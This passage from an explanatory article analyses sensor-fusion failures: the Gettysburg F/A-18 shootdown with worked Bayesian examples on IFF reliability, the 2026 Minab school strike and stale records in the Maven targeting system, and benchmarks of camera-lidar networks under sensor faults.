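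The lack of cohesion was partly due to how the group divided its work. An officer on the carrier controlled the fighters, while Gettysburg controlled the defensive missiles. The group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior intervenes. The carrier's staff could have cancelled the engagement but gave no order for almost five minutes, even after someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The launches were less than a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second one. The investigators still thought the admiral in charge should have prevented it.

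They also found that people had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

The evidence for human error is strong, but it does not rule out the equipment as a factor. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it describes and with the investigators' references to deficient equipment. The human and technical problems were closely linked. Shukla recounts that the ship had five IFF failures and resets in the last five hours and did not report them to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF on every US unit. Better equipment could have identified the jets, and a crew that knew its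 equipment was faulty could have looked for other evidence.

### What silence from a transponder is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much identifying an aircraft depends on knowing the state of the equipment. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an approaching aircraft has a 5% probability of being hostile, or odds of 1 to 19. The ship sends an IFF query, which a hostile aircraft would never answer, and gets no reply.

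When the equipment is working, a friendly transponder fails to answer 2% of the time. Silence is therefore 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02). This raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile to 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%.

If the crew knows that the equipment gets an answer from friendly aircraft only half the time, the ratio is 1/0.5, or 2. The odds become 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%.

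Usually nobody knows for certain whether the equipment is working. If h is the probability that it is, the chance of silence from a friendly aircraft is an average of the two cases:

P(silence if friendly) = h × 0.02 + (1 − h) × 0.5

When h is 90%, this comes to 6.8%, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile falls from 72% to 44%. Even a modest doubt about the equipment makes a large difference because a friendly aircraft is 25 times as likely to be silent when the equipment is faulty.

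The system can reduce the doubt by querying an aircraft already known to be friendly, such as one that has just left the carrier. If that aircraft doesn't answer, h drops from 90% to about 26%. The table shows how this changes the assessment of the original, unidentified aircraft.

| What the system knows about its IFF | Chance that a friendly aircraft is silent | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the aircraft is hostile |
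|---|---|---|---|
| It is working | 2% | 50 | 72% |
| It is 90% likely to be working | 6.8% | 14.7 | 44% |
| It was 90% likely to be working, but a known friendly aircraft has just failed to answer | 37% | 2.7 | 12% |
| It produces an answer half the time | 50% | 2 | 10% |

Silence from a second unidentified aircraft can be reassuring. Suppose that each of two aircraft has a 5% chance of being hostile, independently of the other, and h starts at 90%. If only one has been queried and is silent, it has a 44% chance of being hostile. If both are silent, the chance for each falls to about 18%, because a fault on the ship is more likely than two attackers. This reasoning fails if missiles tend to arrive in groups, since one hostile aircraft then makes another more likely. A crew under attack from salvos of missiles could reasonably conclude that a second silent aircraft makes it more likely that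 both are hostile.

A fusion system must therefore estimate the health of its own sensors. But doing so does not correct a wrong starting probability. A crew that believes every friendly aircraft has landed might start at 50% instead of 5%, and would then reach 67% even with a likelihood ratio of only 2. This is one reason the missed planning and training mattered on Gettysburg.

Firing can also be the better choice even when a missile is unlikely. If a commander considers a missile hit on the ship ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, and must choose immediately, firing has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of a missile exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The 10% in the example is just above that threshold. The argument against firing is much stronger when there is time to ask someone, and the investigators concluded that there was.

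### How engineers can build in a sensor's health

According to Shukla, the cruiser's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown, where the design specification allows none. If failures occur at a constant rate, the system's reliability over four hours, meaning its chance of running that long without a failure, is exp(−4 × 11/24), or about 16%. At the rate recorded in the last five hours, which was one failure an hour, it is about 2%.

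The likelihood ratio of a missing reply also depends on how many replies each failure loses, so these figures alone are not enough to calculate it. A fault that clears in a minute does less harm than one that lasts an hour. A system can measure the loss more directly by counting how often known friendly aircraft answer. It can also send test signals through its own receiver and compare IFF with Link 16, though that comparison is weaker if both pass through the same faulty software.

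Health estimates also need to change quickly. An average over the past week would not have shown the worse rate of the last few hours, while an estimate from only the last two replies would vary widely by chance. One solution is to give recent replies more weight and to lower the estimate immediately after a reset or an error message. An operator may have to decide without any estimate if too few known friendly aircraft are in range.

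Each measurement needs a time stamp and an expiry limit. The sensor should add the stamp when it takes the measurement. If the computer adds the stamp later, a message delayed in a queue for 40 seconds will look new.

How long a position remains useful depends on how far the aircraft could have strayed from its predicted path. A jet flying at 300 knots that makes an ordinary turn, with a sideways acceleration equal to gravity, will be about 500 m from its predicted straight path after 10 seconds and about 4 km away after 30. If the software matches replies to tracks only within 500 m, it should stop matching against an old position after about 10 seconds. Database records also go out of date, though usually over months or years.

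Identity can remain valid for longer than position. An aircraft that gave a valid Mode 5 reply ten minutes ago is still friendly if the system has tracked it continuously and has not confused it with another, so deleting the identity after 10 seconds would discard good evidence. If the radar loses the track, as Eyer believes happened during the helicopter landing, the system can keep the last confirmed identity and position. When a new track appears nearby, it can alert the operator that a friendly aircraft disappeared there two minutes earlier. It should not transfer the friendly label automatically, because a missile could be in the same area.

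An "unknown" output does not by itself prevent a crew from misidentifying an aircraft. Gettysburg's screens labelled the jets "unknown", and the crew still took them for missiles. Eyer writes that during an attack, ships are supposed to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, a crew would treat an "unknown" aircraft almost the same as a hostile one.

The label would be more useful if it included a reason. "No reply, IFF working" suggests a possible threat, whereas with "no reply, IFF faulty" the crew would know to look for another source. On Gettysburg, the crew could have asked the carrier by voice, since its approach controllers were already in contact with the leading jet. The rules for firing also need to allow this check when there is time. Delay is dangerous if the track really is a missile, so the system should show how many seconds remain to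 check.

Fault warnings have to stay visible when the watch changes. A restart may clear a fault message without fixing the fault, so the next operators see a normal screen. A better system would keep the failure history through restarts, mark the affected tracks, require the incoming watch to acknowledge any unresolved problem, and send the warning to the rest of the strike group. With 11 failures a day, a separate alarm for each would soon become easy to ignore, so a single standing notice that IFF replies are unreliable would probably work better.

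Officials told TWZ that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, and that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. They also announced 15 training initiatives. Combining equipment fixes with training fits the evidence better than either remedy alone. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, likewise wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and proficiency, Air Force Times reported.

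In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the losses to Kuwaiti friendly fire, citing unnamed sources. The article does not establish an official cause or show that an identification system failed.

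## The Minab school strike, 2026: old information in a targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American target records still classified it as a Guard facility. The target was a building whose record had been wrong for years, whereas crews in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases had a minute or so to identify a moving object.

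US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that uses AI to combine intelligence from many sources. Officials say that a record was outdated, that a correction never reached it, and that staff expected the software to detect the problem. No public evidence shows that a machine-learning model mistook the school for a base.

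### How the facts became public

The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by late November 2026, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic.

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal investigation had found US forces likely responsible for the strike (cited in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, 2026, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). One source told Bloomberg that Centcom had received the findings in April and was still reviewing them (cited in Kommersant, *Bloomberg рассказал об ошибках США, приведших к атаке на школу в Иране*).

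In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the Armed Services Committee, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the work is unfinished.

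The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation that Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits to Bloomberg. The reporters interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry and more than two dozen other people, none of whom agreed to be named. The officials said they could share only limited information. Outsiders can check the satellite images, but they depend on these interviews for what happened inside Centcom.

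The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame, and he said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

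Counts of the dead differ:

- The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- The UN mission cites a count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, which the Minab prosecutor released on 9 April, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*.
- Military Times attributes a figure of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials.
- The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) attributes a figure of at least 175 to Iranian state media.

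An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News in March that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed its figures. Several of these counts come at least partly from Iranian authorities, so their rough agreement does not establish the exact number.

### How the record became wrong

The school and the base were once a single site. The Associated Press concluded from satellite images and maps that the building had been fenced off and turned into a school more than a decade before the strike (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amnesty International also examined satellite images in *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). These analyses and the press accounts give the following history.

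| Date | Change or observation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appears between the school and the base | Amnesty International, as cited by Military Times |
| By 2017 | Work on walls and separate entrances appears complete | Los Angeles Times |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Los Angeles Times |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notes the changes | Los Angeles Times |
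| 1 December 2025 | An image shows people in front of the school, with paintwork that appears newer than in September 2024 | Amnesty International |

The analyst entered the 2019 note in a system not connected to the primary military intelligence database, which the military uses to choose targets. The database therefore kept the old classification for more than six years. According to Military Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Centcom had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

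The evidence suggests that the missiles hit the school because it was targeted, not because they were aimed at the base and missed. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building was on a US target list. Images of the compound also show damage to half a dozen other buildings. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that the images showed "very precise targeting" (Michigan Public, 2026). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly struck the coordinates they were given, though he had no inside knowledge. In terms of sensor fusion, the building's position was correct but its identity was wrong, so more accurate missiles or coordinates would not have saved the school.

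### What Maven combines

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar data and signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions). Maven displays the results in one program, where staff can classify targets, choose weapons and plan strikes. It also uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

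This is fusion in a broader sense than combining two radar readings. Sensors tracking an aircraft measure the same object at nearly the same time, but Maven can show a drone image that is seconds old beside a database record that is years old, and both may look equally current. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, about 60% according to Pentagon data, matters little in the Minab case because the building was already on the list.

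Before the war, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, people involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times. The faster processing did not make the underlying records more current, and the correction for Minab had been in another system since 2019. A system that processes information quickly can still adapt slowly, because its conclusions cannot change until new evidence reaches it.

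Officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why they did. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

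Palantir has an interest in this reading of the contracts, which are not public. If the reading is correct, Maven may have worked as specified and so been reliable in the narrow sense. The targeting process as a whole was not robust, because it could not cope with a building that had changed use. The 2003 Patriot classification rules had the same weakness, since they also met their specification but did not suit the war in which the Army used them.

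### Were people or AI to blame?

Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials told Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, that people were to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that the military selects in advance. Centcom has compiled a list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers review it. Experts said the site would have been removed from the list had anyone identified it as a school.

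Reviewers would also have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they commonly requested that computer-vision software compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison. The weakness is that the strongest check depends on someone already being suspicious. A reviewer who sees only a recent image, labelled as a military compound, has little reason to request a comparison.

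Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can examine more information than people can. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. A search could well have found these, but only if someone had set the software to look. Even if AI could have prevented the error, the AI in use may still have contributed to it.

The Pentagon inquiry reportedly lists overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, haste, and staff cuts. This conflicts less with the former officials' account than it first appears to, because people both kept the old record and assumed that software would catch it. Karen Gibson, a former Centcom director of intelligence, told a panel in March that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". That settles who should answer for the strike, but engineers still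 need to know how the software affected the decision.

Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had removed one possible check. The teams shrank by about 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and included mapping nearby civilian buildings. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

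### What did the software recommend?

Public accounts do not establish whether Maven itself recommended striking the school. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site went into Maven with other potential targets and "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". This wording does not make clear whether the software ranked the site, staff ranked it using the software, or commanders had already decided to hit every Guard naval facility they knew of.

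Accounts also differ on what Claude does within Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents, although he also writes that Maven can suggest targets. Neither account shows what Claude did with the Minab site, if anything. To find out, investigators would need Maven's logs showing the records it received about the site, any ranking it produced, and what the staff saw.

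Even if Maven ranked the site highly, the ranking would not have been evidence that the site was military. A program that ranks targets estimates how useful a strike would be if the target's classification is right, without checking the classification. A site wrongly recorded as an important naval headquarters would rank highly, just as a real one would. Staff who treat the rank as confirmation of the record are mistaken, because the rank is based on that record.

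### Why repeated evidence can mislead

Suppose ten reports all describe a building as military, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of that conclusion. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply:

3 × 3 × 3 × … (ten times) = 3¹⁰ = 59,049

If the other nine reports copy the first, they will agree with it whether it is right or wrong. Each copy then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio is 3 × 1⁹ = 3. Starting from odds of 1 to 9 that the building is military, ten independent reports would raise the probability from 10% to 99.98%, while one report and nine copies would raise it only to 25%.

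Real reports are often somewhere in between. Suppose that an analyst who examines a building afresh calls it military 90% of the time if it is military and 30% of the time if it is civilian. If each later analyst has a probability c of simply copying the first report, then an agreeing report has a likelihood ratio of

(c + (1 − c) × 0.9) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.3)

The table applies this to ten reports that all call the building military, starting from odds of 1 to 9.

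| Chance that each later report is a copy | Likelihood ratio of each later report | Total for all ten | Probability that the building is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 59,049 | 99.98% |
| 10% | 2.46 | About 9,900 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1.46 | About 91 | 91% |
| 90% | 1.06 | About 5.3 | 37% |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 25% |

Double counting also means that adding sources with a shared origin can make a system less responsive to good evidence. Suppose a system has one report and nine copies of it, and then receives an image showing a playground, which is 100 times as likely at a school as at a base. If the system counted the ten reports as one, the image correctly lowers the probability that the building is military to about 0.3%. If it counted all ten as independent, the probability is still 98.5%.

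Nobody has reported that Maven multiplied likelihood ratios in this way at Minab, or how many of its 150 inputs concerned the school. The 2019 note also seems to have been missing from the targeting process rather than outweighed by other evidence. But people can count the same evidence twice without using a formula. If one old record is the source for a map label, a target list entry and a line in a legal summary, a reviewer may mistake them for three independent confirmations.

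Successive reviews are also less likely to catch an error if they all rely on the same information. Targets traditionally pass through six groups: analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each group independently had a 50% chance of noticing an error, only one error in 64 would get past them all. But if all six relied on the same record and image, the rest would probably miss any error that the first missed.

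### Recording where each item came from

The most direct remedy is to store each item's provenance, meaning who or what made the original observation, when, and which earlier items went into it. Software can then trace each report to its origin and count every origin once. If ten reports come from three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined likelihood ratio is 27.

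The record has to include the underlying data as well as the author. Two analysts who study the same 2015 photograph may write different reports, but both will be out of date if the building changed use in 2016. A language model's summary also needs links to the documents it drew on, or it will look like a new source.

This takes work, and analysts would have to reconstruct the history of old records by hand, where possible. Intelligence agencies also hide their sources, even from other parts of the government. An agency could give each source a code, so that readers could tell when two reports share a source without learning what it is. However, another agency that sees the same code on several reports might still learn something about the source.

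Provenance could have shown the people choosing targets how old the record was, but to get the 2019 note to them, the two databases also needed a link, for example through the building's coordinates. Automatic links by location can be wrong when sites are less than 100 yards apart, as the school and the naval installation were. A note about the school could be attached to the base, or the reverse.

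### Combining estimates when their dependence is unknown

Sometimes engineers cannot find out whether two estimates share an origin. Covariance intersection is a method for combining them without assuming that their errors are independent. For a single quantity such as distance, the formulas are

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

x = σ² × (ωx₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω)x₂/σ₂²)

The symbols are the same as in inverse-variance weighting, plus ω, a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to minimize the combined error σ. Unlike the ordinary weighting formula, this one uses shares, ω and 1 − ω, that add up to 1, so the same information cannot count twice. If a system receives ten copies of a reading with an error of 10 m and treats them as independent, it reports an error of about 3.2 m. With covariance intersection, it still reports 10 m.

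For the sensors with errors of 30 m and 10 m, the best choice is to use the 10 m sensor alone. This gives up the improvement to 9.5 m that combining them would bring if their errors were independent.

The method is more useful when sensors are good at different things. Suppose one sensor has an error of 10 m from east to west and 100 m from north to south, and another has the opposite pattern. If their errors were independent, the combined error would be about 10 m in each direction. Covariance intersection, with ω at one half, gives about 14 m in each. That is larger, but it holds for any correlation between the sensors' errors, and it is far better than the 100 m error each sensor has in its weak direction.

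A similar rule for combining reports about identity raises each report's likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. Ten reports with a ratio of 3, each raised to the power of one tenth, multiply to 3. This is correct if the reports are copies, but it discards nearly all the evidence if they are independent. A commander could then wait for confirmation that analysts had already supplied. It therefore makes sense to trace the reports' origins where possible and use this conservative rule for the rest.

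Covariance intersection would not by itself have protected the school. Its guarantee holds only if no input's stated error is too small, and an old record marked as fully certain fails that condition before any data are combined.

### Conclusions that expire

A system can give each conclusion a date and require someone to renew it, so that old records don't keep full confidence. How long a conclusion should last before renewal depends on how often such sites change. If a fraction λ of buildings change use each year at a constant rate, the probability that a correct classification is still correct after t years is exp(−λt), the same formula used for a radar's reliability.

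Suppose 3% of sites change use each year (an invented figure). A classification known to be right at the start would have a 97% chance of still being right after one year and a 74% chance after ten. To keep that probability above 95%, analysts would need to recheck each site about every 20 months. A known change, such as a new wall, should trigger an earlier review.

Renewing classifications takes a lot of work when the list is long. In the first weeks of the war, the Pentagon announced strikes on 13,000 targets, according to Wattan News Agency. Renewing that many classifications every 20 months would require about 7,800 reviews a year, or 21 a day. Military planners could set longer intervals for remote missile silos and shorter ones for buildings in towns, where a change of use is more likely and a mistake would kill more people.

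A renewal also needs a new observation. If an analyst opens the old record, finds nothing wrong with it and updates the date, the record will look current even though nobody has re-examined the building. This would arguably be worse than leaving the old date, which at least lets the reader see that the information is old. The system should store the date of the latest observation separately from the date of the latest review.

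If classifications lapse, commanders might lose a valid target when they need it. To avoid this, a lapsed record could trigger an urgent check instead of automatic removal from the list.

### Searching for evidence against a target

The 2018 image and the school's website were available before the strike, so a search had a good chance of finding evidence that the site was civilian. Such a search has to go beyond the target database, because a second program that reads only the same record will repeat its errors, even if the check is thorough.

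Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well they work without figures for missed errors and false alarms. It is also unclear how far the functions search beyond the intelligence already in Maven.

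Much of the work of checking targets comes from false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that a check finds 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag about 58 targets, only 8 of them wrong, and miss 2 wrong ones. If a person needs two hours to examine each flagged target, the work takes about 116 hours. A team of ten could finish in a day and a half, but one person would need nearly three working weeks. With too few staff or too little time, reviewers may start dismissing the warnings.

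An enemy could also exploit the search for signs of civilian use by painting a playground on a real base or creating a fake website for it. These signs should therefore prompt further observation, such as watching whether children arrive in the morning, and should not automatically take a site off the target list.

Planners usually have more time for this with a fixed building than with an approaching aircraft. The deadline at Minab came from the plan to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Removing every doubtful site from such a plan has a military disadvantage, but in the example, planners who postponed all 58 flagged targets would still have had 942 for the first day.

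## Experiments on neural networks that combine cameras and lidar

Patriot and Aegis combine evidence using rules that engineers wrote, whereas a neural network learns from examples how far to rely on each sensor. Researchers have published many tests of such networks with a degraded sensor, mostly using the cameras and lidar of self-driving cars. In several of these tests, a network with one good sensor and one faulty one did worse than a similar network with only the good one.

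### How a network combines two sensors

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. If a pulse comes back after 200 nanoseconds, it has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Thousands of these measurements make up a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but its points are sparse and have no colour. A camera records colour and fine detail but needs light and does not measure distance directly. Rain and fog degrade the data from both sensors.

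Engineers classify fusion by the stage at which the two kinds of data meet:

- Early fusion combines raw measurements, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching pixel.
- Middle fusion first converts each sensor's data into features, lists of numbers that describe edges, shapes and other patterns, and then merges the features. Researchers also call it deep or feature-level fusion.
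- Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and combines the two lists of detected objects.

Middle fusion can find an object too faint for either sensor alone, because it adds up weak evidence from both before deciding. But damage to one sensor's data also enters the merged features, where it is hard to separate from the rest. Late fusion makes it easier to ignore one sensor, but each detector discards its faint evidence before the results are combined.

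A network trained only on good images paired with good lidar scans comes to depend on both. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the examples, and if both sensors work in every example, relying on both never causes an error. Inverse-variance weighting gives a simpler example of the problem. Suppose a coarse sensor has a weight of 0.1 and a fine sensor has a weight of 0.9. If the fine sensor stops and the software receives a zero in place of its reading, a coarse reading of 1,040 m becomes a fused estimate of 104 m. A network has millions of weights, but a blank image can distort its features in much the same way.

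Losing one sensor can greatly reduce accuracy. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested BEVFusion, a well-known network that merges camera and lidar features on an overhead map, on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The test measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds more objects with fewer false alarms. BEVFusion scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 without the camera and 1.1 without the lidar.

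### The 2023 benchmark of seven systems

In *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first systematic tests, using seven open-source networks: three that detect cars, two that track objects and two that estimate the distance to every pixel. Four used middle fusion and two used late fusion. The seventh used "weak" fusion, in which a box around an object in the image determines which lidar points the network examines.

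The team took real driving recordings from a dataset called KITTI and added three kinds of simulated fault:

- corrupted signals: eleven types of damage, including rain, fog, darkness, blur and noise, each at three levels of severity;
- misalignment: a lidar rotated by 0.5° to 2° from its assumed direction, or data from one sensor arriving 0.1 to 0.5 seconds late;
- signal loss: the removal of 10% to 100% of the camera's pixels or the lidar's points.

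They then divided each network's performance with the fault by its performance on clean data. Among the corrupted signals, fog did the most harm. On average, the networks kept 29% of their clean performance in fog, compared with 72% in rain, 83% in darkness and 96% in excessive brightness.

To check whether the simulated weather was realistic, the team trained classifiers to distinguish real rain and fog from clear conditions. The classifiers recognised about 98% of the simulated scenes. The simulation therefore reproduces features that classifiers use to identify real rain and fog, but it may not cause the same detection errors as real weather.

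Small misalignments were just as damaging. Turning the lidar by 1° about the most sensitive axis left the three car detectors with less than 10% of their performance. At 2°, six of the seven networks scored zero according to the paper's table, or five according to its text. An error of 2° shifts a point 30 metres away by about a metre. For the two trackers, a lidar delay of 0.3 seconds cut performance by nearly 60%, while the same delay in the camera cut it by only 10% to 20%.

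A detector can find objects and still score zero. The benchmark accepted a detection only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one exceeded 70% of the total space they covered. If a box of the right size sits 35 cm too far to one side of a car 1.8 m wide, the overlap is only 67% and the detection counts as a miss. That precision matters more for driving past another car in a narrow street than for a crew that only wants to know whether a vehicle is there.

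All seven networks scored zero without any lidar data. Without the camera, three scored zero and the other four kept between 13% and 58% of their performance. The three included both late-fusion systems, which is surprising because their lidar detectors did not need the camera.

The late-fusion systems seem to have failed because of how they combined the lists of camera and lidar detections. Gao and colleagues modified one of these systems so that confident lidar detections counted even without a match from the camera. With the camera gone, its score rose from zero to 94% of clean performance. The lidar detector had evidently been finding the cars, but the fusion step had discarded them.

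Suppose that a camera detector and a lidar detector each find 90% of objects, independently of each other. A system that requires both to agree finds 81% of objects, while one that accepts a detection from either finds 99%. If the camera fails, the first system finds nothing and the second still finds 90%, but the second also accepts every false alarm from either detector.

### When two sensors do worse than one

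The 2023 scores compare a damaged system with its undamaged performance, so they do not show whether it would have done better without the faulty sensor. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) tests this for networks that label every lidar point with the type of object it belongs to and separate one object from the next. It uses a measure called panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a network recognises with how accurately it outlines them.

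The UP-Fuse paper reports two experiments on its own network, UP-Fuse, and three published ones, each in a lidar-only version and a version that fuses lidar with camera data. The first experiment removed the camera from the fused versions. The second trained the networks on 630 daytime scenes and tested them on 15 nighttime scenes.

| Network | Lidar only | Both sensors working | Fused version, camera removed | Camera removed, compared with lidar only | Night, compared with lidar only |
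|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | −5.0 | −3.1 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | −4.2 | −2.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | −4.6 | −2.1 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | −1.2 | +0.1 |

All four fused networks did worse than their lidar-only versions when the camera was removed, although their training had included examples with a missing camera. The night result is more troubling in one respect, because it comes from real recordings made with working cameras, which would not count as failures in a reliability figure. But fifteen scenes are a small sample, and four types of object, including buses, did not appear in them.

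Misalignment can cause larger losses. IAL lost 8.3 points when the researchers introduced a 5° error between the camera and the lidar. That left it at about 72, below the 77.0 of its lidar-only version. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) gives examples of leading networks losing 5 to 16 points through sensor failure and misalignment.

These results do not mean that fusion is a bad idea. LCPS gains 6.4 points from a working camera and loses 4.2 when the camera is missing, so the fused version has the better average as long as the camera is missing less than a certain share of the time:

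break-even share = gain / (gain + loss) = 6.4 / (6.4 + 4.2) = 60%

IAL gains 3.1 points when the cameras work and loses 4.6 when they fail, so it breaks even on average if the cameras fail about 40% of the time. Few cameras fail that often. But an average is more useful to a car maker than to an army, because an enemy can lay smoke just before an attack, when correct identification matters most.

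One option is to keep a lidar-only network in reserve and switch to it when the camera fails. This requires storing a second network, but it should work well for a dead camera, which is easy to detect. Knowing when to switch is harder at night, because the camera keeps producing images and parts of them are still useful.

### Why bad data can be worse than no data

*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes this second kind of fault as "corrupted-but-present". The sensor is connected, synchronised and correctly aligned, and its data have the expected format, but their content is wrong. A check that only looks for missing data will not detect the fault.

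A network that can handle a missing sensor may still fail when a sensor's data is corrupted. Thai and colleagues tested MoME, a detector designed to withstand sensor failures, on nuScenes. It scored 42.4 with no lidar data, but only 10.8 when the lidar data contained crosstalk, a form of interference between lidar signals. Three other detectors have published scores above 67 under crosstalk, so the low score may be specific to MoME or to the version the team reproduced.

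Essl and colleagues' results may contain another example. In the most severe level of what the paper calls "camera fog", their modified version of BEVFusion scored 35.7 on the nuScenes detection score, a broader measure that also counts errors in position, size and speed. With the camera removed, it scored 69.6. Switching off the camera would therefore have nearly doubled the score if the fog affected only the images, but the comparison is much weaker evidence if the fog also degraded the lidar data, as real fog does.

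One of the networks in the 2023 benchmark behaved similarly, keeping 58% of its performance with no camera image but failing when it received an image with many of the pixels missing. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining pixels interfered with the result. A network can also learn to disregard a blank image because it is the same every time, whereas damaged images vary and may resemble real objects.

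### Four remedies and their costs

The table gives one example of each main remedy. The tests differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Fault | Result with the fault | Result on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding sensors in training (SB-BEVFusion) | No camera | 64.5, compared with 56.4 for BEVFusion | 67.4, compared with 66.9 |
| Weighting by uncertainty (UP-Fuse) | No camera | 1.2 points below lidar only, compared with 4.2 to 5.0 for other networks | 80.7, compared with 79.6 without the remedy |
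| Routing between sub-networks (MoME) | No lidar | 42.4, compared with 0.0 for SparseFusion | 71.2, compared with 71.0 |
| Repairing features (added to Focals Conv-F) | Average of 20 types of corruption | 77.0, compared with 73.7 without repair | 86.0, compared with 85.9 |

None of the four shows a cost on clean data in these figures, but other tests and measures do show small ones.

#### Withholding sensors in training

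The simplest remedy is to blank out one sensor's data at random in some of the training examples. A network that relies too heavily on having both sensors then makes errors during training, and its weights change to reduce them.

Essl and colleagues did this more systematically, using every example three times (with both sensors, with only lidar and with only the camera) and shuffling the resulting examples. They also took a plain average of the features instead of using BEVFusion's method of merging them. The network skips the averaging when only one sensor is available.

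The encoders, which turn raw data into features, were unchanged. The same lidar features that had given BEVFusion a score of 56.4 without a camera now gave 64.5. The new training and merging thus recovered about 8 of the roughly 10.5 points that BEVFusion had lost without the camera. Most of the loss had therefore come from the network's dependence on the camera rather than from a lack of information in the lidar data.

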